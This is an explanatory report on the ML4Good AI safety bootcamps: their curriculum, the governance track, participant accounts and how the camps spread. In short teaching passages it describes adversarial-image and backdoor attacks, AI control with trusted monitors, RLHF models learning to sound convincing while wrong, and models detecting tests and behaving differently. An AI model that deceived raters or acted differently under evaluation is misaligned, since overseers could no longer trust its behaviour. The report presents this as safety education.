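Several participants who have written about a camp describe it as intense. The master's student in Blackpool found that people often achieved less in the late sessions, and advised future participants to keep a day or two free after the camp to recover. *Reflections on ML4Good* notes that the German camp had no weekend break, though EffiSciences had planned a free afternoon in the middle of an early camp.

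ML4Good made the days lighter during 2024. Work in Blackpool ended at 21:00 in March and at 19:30 in September, and the organisers have since cut two days from the camp. They may have cut them for other reasons, but they must have known about the complaints, since they asked participants for feedback every day. Even so, the participant in Lyon found seven full days intense, especially when late dinners led to long discussions.

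A more serious complaint was about wellbeing. One participant in the March 2024 camp said that many of the group, and perhaps most, struggled emotionally during the ten days, and that impostor syndrome was common. The participant praised the teachers for creating a supportive atmosphere but wanted some organised form of help. The organisers agreed that this needed work. A reader who attended the 2025 French camp later commented that ML4Good had improved on some of the March participant's criticisms, but did not say whether wellbeing was one of them. Such struggles may be hard to avoid in a camp that deliberately mixes beginners with people who have years of experience.

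In March the teachers spent an hour or more each evening reading the daily feedback forms and planning changes while the participants relaxed, and one participant admired them for it. *Reflections on ML4Good* describes using the forms at the camp in Germany to complain that there were too many of them. In Blackpool that September, the teachers collected feedback at the end of the working day, as part of the timetable.

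Some people also complained that the lectures were too technical, and others that they were not technical enough. The frankest criticism of how the camps were organised came from ML4Good's own staff, who said in 2025 that managing several at once was very difficult and that disorganisation had sometimes caused mistakes. They had not yet found a system that solved the problem.

These accounts may not be representative, because their writers are a small, self-selected group, and people who left early or lost interest have little reason to write. ML4Good had held 11 camps by early 2025, which at about 20 people each would make more than 200 participants, and only a handful have published anything about their stay.

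The camps also encourage people to write. The software engineer wrote the September 2024 account in a writing group that participants had formed as one of their commitments, and the participant in Lyon had promised to write more in public. The author in Singapore thanked the camp's coordinator for feedback on the text. This doesn't make the accounts dishonest, and several contain pointed criticism. They are most reliable on facts such as hours and activities, and on problems their authors had no reason to invent, but their enthusiasm is a poor guide to how the average participant felt.

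### After the last day

ML4Good offers participants little support after the camp. In 2025 its staff mentioned occasional meetups at conferences and updates on the organisation's work. In 2026 it held an alumni meetup at EAG London, a large effective altruism conference. Applicants also agree, without signing anything, to complete surveys after the camp. These mainly help the organisers measure their results.

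In its early days, EffiSciences had hoped to do more by recruiting project mentors. Such long-term support would be difficult at ML4Good's present size. Its staff planned 12 camps for 2025, with about 240 participants at 20 per camp, and talking with each of them for an hour a month would have required more than one full-time employee.

Participants therefore have to support each other. They leave with a partner or a group, a list of commitments and a chat channel with people they know well. These arrangements cost ML4Good nothing, but they can fail easily, as EffiSciences' study groups did. At the March 2024 camp, the organisers encouraged participants to arrange one-to-one conversations, and one participant admitted forgetting to do so even though everyone was living in the same building.

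## What does the technical track teach?

The technical track starts with the software for building neural networks and ends with a small project that each participant chooses. In between, participants write a language model, train a simple agent that learns by trial and error, and examine a network's internal workings. Lectures and discussions about AI risk run alongside the coding and have taken up a growing share of the time.

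EffiSciences set out the technical programme day by day in its early French flyer. The first code repository, which the GitHub user jtv199 has copied as *ai-safety-ml4g*, has nearly the same sequence. The fullest list of exercises for later camps is in ML4Good's newer repository, *ML4G 2.0*. In its summer call, ML4Good (2026) described who the technical track suits but named no topics.

### PyTorch, images and optimisation

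On the first morning of an early camp, participants learned to use PyTorch. They worked with tensors, which are grids of numbers. A neural network is a long series of operations on tensors, and PyTorch can calculate how a small change in any of the numbers would affect the result.

Participants spent the afternoon writing ResNet, a convolutional network that recognises images. In a convolutional network, small filters slide across an image and respond to local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these patterns into larger shapes. ResNet also has skip connections, which add a layer's input x to its computed result F(x) before passing the sum on. Transformers have them too, so this was useful preparation even for participants who only cared about language models.

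The second day was about training. A network's loss, L, measures how wrong its answers are on the training examples. The gradient, ∇L, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training repeatedly moves the network's weights a little the other way:

w ← w − η∇L

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. Participants wrote three versions of this procedure themselves. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. RMSProp takes smaller steps for weights that have recently had large gradients, and Adam combines this scaling with a running average of past gradients. Participants also experimented with hyperparameters, the settings a programmer chooses before training, such as the learning rate.

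The exercise matters for safety because the formula includes only the loss, not what the developers intended. A network can therefore reach a low loss by learning the wrong rule, like the model in EffiSciences' hackathon that detected chest drains instead of collapsed lungs.

In the afternoon, participants used the same mathematics to attack a network. ML4Good's newer repository still has a notebook on one such attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image x to increase the loss:

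x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

If ε is small, a person may notice no difference between the two images, but the network gives a different answer. A patch attack changes only one small area, which could be printed as a sticker. Participants in the early camps also built a backdoor, in which an attacker adds training images that contain a trigger, such as a coloured square, and labels them wrongly. The trained model then works normally except on images that contain the trigger. A good test score is therefore weak evidence about inputs that nobody tested, which is a basic difficulty in showing that any AI system is safe.

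### Writing GPT-2

Participants spent the entire third day on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is a transformer, an architecture that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. LxMLS's teaching page *Transformers Day 4* lists GPT-4 and Claude among the systems that use this architecture, so participants can learn the main parts of a modern chatbot from a much smaller and older model.

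*Transformer tutorial* describes GPT-2's one task as predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the previous ones. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, adds information about its position, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. It then gives every possible next token a probability. In the camp's description of the exercise, "from scratch" means that participants write these parts themselves instead of loading a finished model.

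The hardest part to understand is usually attention, the only step in which information moves from one token to another. GPT-2 uses causal self-attention, which lets a token draw on itself and earlier tokens but not on later ones:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + mask)V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, which the model calculates from the tokens using learned weights. Calvin University's *376 Lab 3* explains a query (a row of Q) as what the current token is looking for, a key (a row of K) as what another token offers, and a value (a row of V) as the information that token provides. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ contains a score for every query-key pair. The number d is the length of each query and key.

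Take the three tokens "The cat sat", with d = 4. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from a camp notebook.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (10, 0) |
| cat | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 10) |
| sat | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (10, 10) |

How much "cat" takes from each token depends on a score, calculated by multiplying the query for "cat" by that token's key, entry by entry, and adding up the results. The score is 1×1 + 1×1 + 0×0 + 0×0 = 2 for "The", 0 for "cat" itself, and 4 for "sat".

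The next step is to divide the scores by √d, which is 2, so they become 1, 0 and 2. This keeps scores in a similar range however long the queries and keys are. Otherwise, long queries and keys would tend to produce large scores, and very large differences between scores would push almost all the weight onto one token and make training difficult.

The mask then adds 0 to the scores for "The" and "cat", and −∞ to the score for "sat", because "sat" comes later. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For "cat", the results are 2.72, 1 and 0, which add up to 3.72, so the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.

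Finally, the weights multiply the values, and the output for "cat" is 0.73 × (10, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 10) = (7.3, 2.7). The same steps for all three tokens give:

| Token | Scores after dividing by √d | Scores after the mask | Weights on The, cat, sat | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1, 1, 2 | 1, −∞, −∞ | 1, 0, 0 | (10, 0) |
| cat | 1, 0, 2 | 1, 0, −∞ | 0.73, 0.27, 0 | (7.3, 2.7) |
| sat | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | (4.2, 7.9) |

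Without the mask, "cat" would have weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so two-thirds of its attention would go to "sat", the word the model has to predict at that point. During training, the model could copy the answer from the next position and learn very little about language. It would then fail in use, when the next word does not exist yet.

The mask has to come before softmax. If a programmer calculated the unmasked weights and then set the last one to zero, "cat" would keep weights of 0.24 and 0.09. These no longer add up to 1, and they still depend on "sat", whose score was part of the total. A simple test for this mistake is to change the last word and run the code again. If the mask works, the outputs for "The" and "cat" stay exactly the same. (In practice, programmers often use a very large negative number instead of −∞. Calvin University's lab uses minus one billion.)

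The smallest version of GPT-2 does this calculation 12 times in parallel in each of its 12 layers. Each parallel calculation, called an attention "head", has its own learned weights and can detect a different pattern.

### Experiments on language models

On the fourth day, participants experimented with GPT-2 using software from Hugging Face, which provides ready-trained models, and tried some introductory methods for examining the model. ML4Good later added an exercise on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text mentions "Marie Dupont" and later contains "Marie" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Marie" and raises the probability that "Dupont" comes next. A researcher can look for such a head by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice and checking which heads, during the repeat, attend to the token after the current token's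 earlier copy. Induction heads are one of the clearer cases in which people can describe what part of a language model is doing, and a participant who has implemented attention already knows most of what they need to understand them.

The newer repository also has notebooks on agents. An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools and act on the results, for example by running code and correcting its own errors. Agents increase the safety risk because they can act on a mistaken answer before anyone has read it. By the Singapore camp of September 2025, agents were among the general machine-learning topics, with optimisers and transformers.

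### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward. The early camps spent only one morning on it, since the afternoon was free. Participants programmed a "vanilla policy gradient", one of the simplest methods. The policy, π(a|s), is the probability of taking action a in situation s. After a trial with total reward R, the method changes the policy's weights in the direction R · ∇log π(a|s), which makes actions that preceded a high reward more likely.

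ML4Good's newer notebooks also include deep Q-networks (DQN) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). A DQN estimates how much future reward each action will bring and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. A2C trains one network to act and another to predict the reward from a given situation, so that an action gets credit only when it turns out better than predicted.

The largest addition was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to make language models behave as assistants. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In its call for the July 2024 camp in Brazil, ML4Good promised that participants would implement and run RLHF.

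The weakness of all these methods is that the reward only approximates what people want. An agent may score points in a way its designers never considered. With RLHF, a model may learn to sound convincing to the people who rate it, even when it is wrong. RLHF is probably the exercise closest to safety work at an AI company, because participants carry out the step in which developers try to shape a model's behavior.

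### Interpretability

The sixth day of the early programme was about interpretability, first for images and then for language. In feature visualisation, participants chose part of a ResNet and adjusted an image until that part responded as strongly as possible. The resulting image gives an idea of what that part detects. They had already used Grad-CAM, which highlights the areas of an image that most influenced the network's answer. In the collapsed lung example, Grad-CAM might highlight the chest drain, showing that the model had learned to rely on the drain rather than the lung itself.

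For language models, they used the "logit lens", which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to show what it would predict at that stage. They also used probing, in which a small, simple model is trained to read a fact from the larger model's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the larger model contains the information, but not that it uses it.

Interpretability appeals to safety researchers because a dangerous model and a safe one might give the same answers in every test. If researchers could see directly why a model gives its answers, they would not have to rely on its behaviour alone. None of the camp's methods comes close to showing this for a large model, and a participant could easily leave trusting them too much.

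### Conceptual sessions and projects

In the first camps, after about seven hours of technical work, participants had evening sessions with a summary of the AGISF readings, talks on AI safety literature and presentations by machine-learning researchers (Dana and colleagues). EffiSciences also advertised workshops on rationality and prediction. On the seventh day, participants reviewed the safety literature and compared "prosaic" with "theoretical" research. Prosaic researchers try to make systems like today's safe, while theoretical researchers look for principles that would also hold for very different systems.

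By 2024 the conceptual sessions had moved into the daytime. *ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp Experience Report* lists that September's topics as timelines, threat models, risks from AI systems, proposed solutions for alignment, and governance. In AI safety, a threat model is an account of how an AI system could cause serious harm, and it affects which research seems useful. Someone who mainly fears that criminals will use AI to make weapons will want tests for dangerous knowledge, while someone who fears a deceptive system will want ways to detect deception. Timelines also affect the choice of research, since a slow project may finish too late.

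At the 2024 German camp, participants also discussed scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI whose work is too difficult or extensive for people to check. *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*, an account by a March 2024 participant, describes discussions about AI safety strategy and which governance measures to prioritise.

These sessions changed some participants' plans more than the coding did. *Experience Report ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp*, by a master's student at the same camp, credits the governance workshops with the student's biggest changes of mind. The student had assumed that a technical background was useless in governance, but learned that policymakers need technical help, for instance with rules on the computing power that AI developers can use. The other March participant arrived hoping to learn interpretability and left thinking that governance, strategy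 and field-building were strong alternatives. Both were technically trained and might otherwise have considered only research, so the change gave them more options. The teachers' choice of topics can therefore affect participants' careers.

The programme ends with reading and a project. EffiSciences's schedule in the first repository gave participants one day to choose a project, one to read about the problem and one to start work in groups, so they had barely begun when they went home. Later participants generally had more time. Their projects in Singapore included red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and AI control (looking for ways to use a model safely even if it might be working against its users). One pair studied the interpretability of language models that also process speech.

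### What changed after the first camps

| Subject | Early camps (2022–23) | Later camps (2024–25) |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | PyTorch, ResNet, optimisers | PyTorch, optimisers |
| Attacks | Adversarial images, backdoors | Adversarial images and patches |
| Language models | GPT-2, first experiments | GPT-2, agents |
| Reinforcement learning | Vanilla policy gradient, with Q-learning in outline | Policy gradient, DQN, A2C, RLHF |
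| Interpretability | Images and language | Mostly language models |
| Evaluations | Not on the programme | Lectures and discussions |
| Governance | No session in the day-by-day programme | Corporate, international and computing-power governance |

The table combines advertisements, participants' accounts and a list of notebooks, so a single camp may not have covered everything in the right-hand column. Even so, it shows that language models mostly replaced image recognition, which had taken up the first day and part of the sixth. ML4Good's newer repository has no ResNet notebook, though it still includes Grad-CAM. The change made sense once language models had become the main concern in AI safety.

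ML4Good added evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, such as whether it could help someone break into a computer system. It had good reason to add them, since AI companies and governments use them to make decisions about new models.

Much of the change happened early in 2024. In its call for the UK camp that began in March, ML4Good still announced seven days of deep learning, followed by three days on safety literature. Participants were to build a ResNet from scratch and adapt BERT, an older language model, to sort texts into categories. But those who attended reported covering RLHF, evaluations and governance, so the organisers must have revised the programme after writing the call or left old text in it. By May they were advertising GPT-2, RLHF and governance for the camp in Brazil, and in March 2025 they used the same description for ML4Good's European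 camps.

ML4Good also lowered its coding requirement, from "relatively strong coding experience" for the March 2024 camp to "some" for the Brazil camp. Good programmers had less of an advantage as the programme became broader.

Later participants also spent less time on technical work. Dana and colleagues reported about seven hours a day at the start of the early camps. The September 2024 timetable set aside two and a half to five hours, depending on whether the afternoon lecture was technical. *Reflections on ML4Good* estimates that the German camp that year was about half technical. In 2025 Oliveira told Gaspar that the technical camps still involved a lot of coding, but that staff had broadened the programme to help participants "make informed choices".

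### Material from ARENA and CeSIA

The first repository listed only MLAB as a model for the programme, while the newer one also lists ARENA. Oliveira said the team had adapted some parts directly from ARENA. Three participants from 2024 also described the notebooks or technical content as a simplified version, a lighter version or a "curated subset" of ARENA's material.

ML4Good had much less teaching time than ARENA, so it had to leave out a great deal. ARENA's report on its second round describes a course of at least 240 hours, with five days on basics and eight on transformers and interpretability. The six technical days in EffiSciences' early programme, minus the free afternoon, come to under 40 hours at seven hours a day. ML4Good offers several notebooks in "normal" and "hard" versions, which helps in a group where some people have never trained a network and others do so professionally.

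ML4Good has come to rely on CeSIA's *AI Safety Atlas* for its conceptual sessions, and CeSIA says on the *AI Safety Atlas* project page that the material is now part of ML4Good's core curriculum. The book has nine chapters, according to CeSIA's *Impact*, and was the main book at the Singapore camp. EffiSciences was already writing a textbook in June 2023, probably an early version of the *Atlas*.

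CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists 15 completed ML4Good camps under courses that used the *Atlas*. The list includes the first camp in 2022, before either CeSIA or the *Atlas* existed, so it overstates the book's use. Segerie designed ML4Good's original curriculum and now directs CeSIA, so ML4Good's adoption of the book is not an independent endorsement. A shared textbook lets new teachers in different countries start from the same text, and participants can read the basic arguments at home to leave more camp time for discussion.

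### How far a beginner gets

Participants describe the results more modestly than EffiSciences did in its early advertising. *Reflections on ML4Good*, written by a participant, says the technical teaching was good enough that the participant could explain transformers to a mathematics undergraduate, but warns that nobody becomes an expert in technical AI safety in ten days, "or frankly even remotely competent".

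Someone who arrives with basic Python and does the preparation can probably expect to understand how a language model produces text, follow the main argument of many safety papers, and change an existing notebook to try a simple experiment. With a partner and a narrow question, they may produce a small project. They will not be ready to plan original research alone and would need much more practice to work as a research engineer. The participant in Singapore was encouraged to learn that there are many introductory projects for people without an advanced degree.

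A little technical knowledge can be useful even to people who will never do research. Dana and colleagues valued the early camps partly because they taught people in governance how AI systems work. The 2026 governance camp in Lyon also included some technical teaching. One participant with no machine-learning background found that it gave them enough vocabulary to read papers about transformers without panicking.

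All of this is self-reported. A short coding task before and after the camp would measure how much participants learned, and another six months later would measure how much they retained. Without such a test, it is hard to say whether the shorter 2026 camps teach noticeably less than the old ones.

### Criticisms of the syllabus

The participant in Germany repeatedly asked for more technical content, but the software engineer who attended the UK camp that September thought some sessions were too technical for part of the group. The engineer suggested simultaneous basic and advanced lectures, and warned people who had already chosen a speciality that they would spend 95% of the camp on other subjects. ML4Good can reduce this problem by offering notebooks of different difficulty or letting advanced participants work on something else, but it cannot remove the problem while it admits such a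 mixed group.

The March 2024 participant who had changed their mind about interpretability made a sharper criticism. They had learned at the camp that interpretability was probably not the best way for most technical people to contribute, yet it took up a large part of the programme. They wanted a syllabus closer to the organisers' priorities, and the organisers agreed. The mismatch may have arisen because the organisers adapted notebooks from a course for engineers and took on some of that course's priorities. A participant in the 2025 French camp later commented that the organisers had updated the curriculum, but didn't say how much interpretability remained.

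The organisers generally answer complaints about depth by saying that motivation matters more than coverage. The same reasoning led them to shorten MLAB and to select applicants based on their plans. Their answer is fair to people who want more of everything, since those people can learn a method like A2C at home from free material.

It is a weaker answer to the complaint about interpretability, which was more about the choice of topics than the amount. If the purpose is to help people decide what to do next, each technical exercise should show them what some kind of safety work is like. The exercises on RLHF, agents and evaluations do this well. DQN is harder to defend, because a newcomer learns little about the jobs open to them from a morning spent on a game-playing algorithm. But people who get a difficult piece of code to work may come to believe they could do technical work, and for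 some of them that may be more valuable than another discussion.

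## What does the governance track teach, and why was it added?

ML4Good taught AI governance at its technical camps before it ran separate governance camps. The UK camp of March 2024 grouped its topics into technical subjects, general strategy, and governance and policy. *Experience Report ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp* lists sessions on international governance, evaluations and compute governance, which means influencing AI through the computing power that developers need. *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024* reports that some participants in that camp already worked on governance. In spring 2025, ML4Good still listed "exploring governance" as part of two camps that also taught deep learning.

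### From a side topic to a separate camp

In June 2023, Dana and colleagues wrote that EffiSciences would put more resources into governance over the next year and create governance versions of some of its technical activities. They wanted to hold training days on governance, reach students at schools of political science and technology policy, and encourage more governance projects at the end of the camps. They did not specifically mention a governance camp.

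They reasoned partly that technical people could be useful in policy by studying rules on computing power, forecasting AI progress or designing safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. This is a good reason to add governance sessions to a technical camp, but not to open a camp to people who cannot code.

The plan also seems to conflict with ExTRA, the theory of change in the same post, in which EffiSciences meant to leave promoting governance measures to other organisations. The two are compatible if EffiSciences saw its task as training people for policy work and expected others to lobby.

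By 2025 the organisers had a stronger reason to run a separate camp because they were now recruiting professionals as well as students. A lawyer or civil servant might be ready to contribute but would gain little from several days of PyTorch training. ML4Good said in its announcement only that it was adapting its technical camps to build the skills needed for governance work.

ML4Good scheduled the first governance camp for 17 to 27 July 2025, two years after EffiSciences published its plan. Early in 2025, it had advertised for someone to develop the curriculum and lead the teaching. Before the camp, Oliveira told Gaspar that the team was still writing the curriculum and that she could not yet describe a typical day. She said the camp would be in France and Segerie would be an instructor. CeSIA later listed the camp as completed.

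Governance became a regular track in 2026. That spring, ML4Good announced governance camps in South Africa and Europe, two of the season's six camps. In its summer call, ML4Good (2026) announced two more in France, for 14 to 22 September and 19 to 27 October.

### The 2025 plan and the 2026 camp in Lyon

According to Oliveira, about 40% of the governance curriculum would come from the technical one. She did not say which parts, but they may have included the technical camps' existing sessions on timelines and threat models as well as lessons on how models work. The rest would introduce participants to different policy agendas, the history of measures such as the EU AI Act, and the approaches of governments around the world. Participants would also attend workshops on communicating with lawmakers and the public.

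The best evidence of what ML4Good has actually taught is a report by one participant in the May 2026 Lyon camp, held ten months after the first governance camp. *Experience Report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* describes the programme as "a bit technical, more conceptual".

| Subject | Plan for July 2025 | Reported from Lyon, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How AI systems work | Part of the 40% from the technical curriculum | Training of language models, transformers, agents, evaluations, alignment, AI control |
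| Policy ideas | Policy agendas, governance frameworks, threat models | Compute governance, timelines, automated AI research, political economy |
| EU rules | History of the AI Act | AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| Rules elsewhere | How governments worldwide approach AI | California, New York and US federal policy |
| Communication | Workshops and public speaking practice | Public opinion; no communication workshop mentioned |
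| Projects and careers | Project planning, career advice and mentorship | A day and a half on a project of the participant's choice |

Most of the plan seems to have survived. The clearest difference is in communication, which Oliveira had emphasised. A lecture on what the public thinks about AI does not give participants practice in explaining a risk to a member of parliament. The organisers may have dropped the workshops when they shortened the camps from ten days to eight, or the participant may not have mentioned them. The participant did enjoy an evening when people presented slides on absurd subjects, which gave them at least some practice in public speaking.

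The participant named only European and American rules. Developers of general-purpose AI can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. The group also discussed how a December 2025 presidential order, which aimed to override state AI laws with a federal policy, was affecting both states.

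Neither state's bill had become law when the first governance camp took place, so the teachers had to rewrite part of the course within a year. Outdated material is a bigger problem for the governance track than for the technical one, where a 2022 lesson on attention still works. CeSIA also has this problem with its teaching material, and in its notes on the audio version of the *AI Safety Atlas* chapter on governance, it warns that a passage about an American executive order is out of date because the Trump administration has revoked the order.

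Several sessions in Lyon also used a recent event as a case study. They discussed Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very capable of attacking computer systems, and Project Glasswing, a programme for using it in defence. Participants also examined the resulting dispute between Anthropic and the White House. The Lyon participant concluded that AI capabilities change within months while policy takes years. The case draws on most of the course, because someone has to test what such a model can do, decide who may use it, and work out whether any existing law applies.

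### How rules on computing power work

CeSIA says the first governance camp used *AI Safety Atlas* materials, so the book's governance chapter is probably a good guide to some of the sessions. In that chapter, *Governance*, Martinet (2024) defines governance to include norms, politics and institutions as well as laws, but concentrates on large-scale risks from the most capable civilian models. The chapter covers how developers build AI, why computing power matters, and what companies, national governments and international bodies can do.

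For the chapter's second version, Martinet, Grey and Cizem divided compute governance into tracking, monitoring, on-chip controls and limitations. The Lyon camp also covered compute governance. A short calculation shows how it works, using illustrative model and chip figures that do not come from camp material.

A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

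N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. For each token, the model performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It needs about four more to calculate how each weight should change. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

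Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest this presumption, but otherwise must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The example model is well above the threshold, but one with 70 billion weights and the same training data would need only 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below it.

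A government that wants to check what developers report can start by tracking chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the larger model would need 9 × 10¹⁰ seconds of work from a single chip, or about a million days. With 10,000 chips, training would take about 104 days. Few organisations own that many advanced chips, and few companies make them, so governments can use sales records to identify who might be able to train such a model. They have no comparable way to track algorithms and data, which people can easily copy.

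Monitoring covers what owners do with their chips. For example, cloud companies could report any customer who rents thousands of chips for months. On-chip controls would build some of the checks into the hardware, perhaps to confirm where a chip is or to stop large numbers of chips from working together without permission. These controls could make the rules harder to evade, but they would also give someone partial control over other people's computers.

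The formula also shows the limits of the threshold. If better methods let a developer produce an equally capable model with a quarter of the operations, it would need only 0.9 × 10²⁵ and fall just below the threshold, though it would be no less dangerous. C also excludes computing power used after training, while a model works on a question, and some models give better answers when they use more of it. Regulators can lower the threshold, but then they will include more harmless models. They can also test what a model can do, which is more relevant but much harder than counting operations.

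### Who can attend, and for which jobs

ML4Good's governance track does not require a technical background, though Oliveira thought a little would help. She hoped to attract people from think tanks, people with experience in government or AI governance, and "super-connectors", presumably people who know many others and can introduce them to each other.

The Lyon group fit this description fairly well. It included lawyers, former consultants and a couple of policy researchers, as well as people with strong technical backgrounds. The participant who wrote about it was a mid-career project manager and a newcomer who had learned about AI safety from books, articles and podcasts. Even so, they found the camp through a channel close to ML4Good's usual circle, the job board of 80,000 Hours, which is a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism.

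The track targets jobs in policy, strategy, operations, media and field-building. People in policy might write proposals for a ministry or comment on a draft law. Strategists compare possible responses to AI risk and decide which deserve money and staff. Operations staff handle work such as hiring, budgets and events. Media work can mean journalism, making videos or handling an organisation's press relations.

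The syllabus prepares people for some of these jobs better than others. Policy and strategy take up much of the course, and communication training would help with media work if the organisers still provide it. Neither the 2025 plan nor the Lyon account includes training in budgets or hiring, so someone who wants an operations job would learn about the field but not how to do the job. This is reasonable for people who already have the skills, like the project manager in Lyon who was looking for governance roles where that experience would count, but less useful for a recent graduate.

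### Is a week enough?

The best argument for teaching policy people how models work is that they will otherwise misjudge what a rule can achieve. An adviser who thinks a model's abilities depend only on its training may put too much trust in a training-compute threshold like the EU's. The Lyon participants learned about agents and ways of running a model after training, which makes that mistake less likely.

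Participants also spent a full session on evaluations, where they learned that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently in use. A law that requires safety tests could then give false reassurance. An adviser needs to know enough to ask the company how it checked for this problem, but doesn't need to be able to write the test.

The participants also learned about AI control, in which a weaker model that developers trust may monitor a stronger one they don't trust. A regulator who has heard of this method can ask a developer what it would do if its attempts at alignment failed. The participant in Lyon found the technical sessions easier than expected, and thought they taught people enough to take part credibly in governance discussions.

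But technical lessons leave less time for policy. Excluding the project, the Lyon camp had about five and a half days for teaching. If the organisers still took 40% of the course from the technical track, they had a little over three days for everything else. In that time, participants can learn what the EU AI Act is for and which developers it affects, but they would need legal training or a lawyer to interpret its exceptions, draft an amendment or advise a company on compliance.

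A camp also cannot replace experience inside an institution. A civil servant learns over years which department will object to a proposal, when a text can still be changed, and whose support it needs. A guest speaker can describe this knowledge, but participants have no chance to practise using it.

Longer programmes can do more about this. Fellows at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, carry out a supervised research project of their choice (*Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*, 2025). Mila, a research institute in Montreal, gives its policy fellows advisers who know AI. Sarah Bérubé, one of the fellows in Mila's *AI Policy Fellowship Publications*, had spent seven years in the Canadian government and had also worked for the OECD's AI team, so she already had the institutional experience that a camp cannot provide when Mila gave her technical advice.

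ML4Good's governance camp is probably most useful to people like her, or to a lawyer who understands legislation but not language models. A week can give them much of what they lack. Participants without a policy background need further training before they can do most policy jobs, and the camp mainly helps them decide whether to pursue policy work. The participant in Lyon, for example, left still unsure whether to work on governance full-time or contribute from a related field, but had decided to apply for the Talos Fellowship, a programme for people who want to work on EU AI policy.

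## How did the camps spread beyond France, and who pays for them?

ML4Good's camps reached Switzerland and Germany in 2023, the UK and Brazil in 2024, and Colombia and Singapore in 2025. ML4Good announced camps in South Africa and Canada for spring 2026. Local groups ran the earliest camps abroad with French help and found money for each one separately. A small central organisation now coordinates the camps, and most of its known funding comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

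### The camps since 2022

| Dates | Place | Host or local partner | Track | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to mid-2023 (two camps) | France | EffiSciences | Technical | Held |
| February 2023 | Switzerland | Lausanne AI Alignment (LAIA) | Technical | Held |
| Summer 2023 | France | EffiSciences | Technical | Probably held |
| 24 August–3 September 2023 | Germany | Three local organisers | Technical | Held |
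| September 2023 | Switzerland | LAIA | Technical | Probably held |
| 28 March–7 April 2024 | UK | Dandelion Labs | Technical | Held |
| 18–28 June 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Technical | Probably held |
| 18–28 July 2024 | Brazil | Condor Initiative | Technical | Held |
| 31 August–10 September 2024 | UK | Dandelion Labs | Technical | Held |
| 23 September–3 October 2024 | Germany | Effective Altruism Germany | Technical | Held |
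| 11–21 April 2025 | Colombia | AI Safety Colombia | Technical | Probably held |
| 16–26 May 2025 | Western Europe | Not stated | Technical | Probably held |
| 6–16 June 2025 | Central Europe | Not stated | Technical | Probably held |
| 17–27 July 2025 | France | Not stated | Governance | Held |
| 20–28 September 2025 | Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Hub | Technical | Held |
| 11–19 April 2026 | Western Europe | Not stated | Technical | Announced |
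| 17–25 April 2026 (two camps) | South Africa | AI Safety South Africa | One in each track | Announced |
| 4–12 May 2026 | France (Lyon) | Not stated | Governance | Held |
| 6–14 May 2026 | Central Europe | Not stated | Technical | Announced |
| 1–9 June 2026 | Canada | Not stated | Technical | Announced |
| 2–10 September 2026 | UK | Not stated | Technical | Announced |
| 14–22 September 2026 | France | Not stated | Governance | Announced |
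| 26 September–4 October 2026 | France | Not stated | Technical | Announced |
| 19–27 October 2026 | France | Not stated | Governance | Still to come |
| No date yet | East Asia | Not stated | Not stated | Expected |

"Held" means that an organiser, partner or participant later described the camp as having taken place. The evidence for camps marked "probably held" is indirect. In early 2025 the organisers put their total so far at 11, which matches the number in the table up to the end of 2024. CeSIA's list of 15 completed camps also matches the table if it includes the four camps from April to July 2025. Neither total proves that a particular camp took place, because the table could include a cancelled camp and omit one that was held.

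ML4Good scheduled four camps for autumn 2026. Three should have finished by 7 October, the last of them on 4 October, but the announcements are the only evidence for them so far. In the call announcing the camps, ML4Good also said it expected to add a date for East Asia within a week.

The table may also be missing some camps. Oliveira told Gaspar that ML4Good was running 12 in 2025, but only five have known dates. Either the organisers ran fewer than they had planned, or they advertised the others less widely. In spring 2025 ML4Good listed Italy among the countries with camps but gave no date. It may have meant a camp it advertised by region, such as the one for Western Europe that May.

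### Lending the camp to local groups

Alumni of the first French camp were the first to copy it. LAIA, which grew out of that camp, organised the Swiss camp of February 2023 with help from EffiSciences. Open Philanthropy, which paid for a ten-day camp at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, described LAIA as a student group there.

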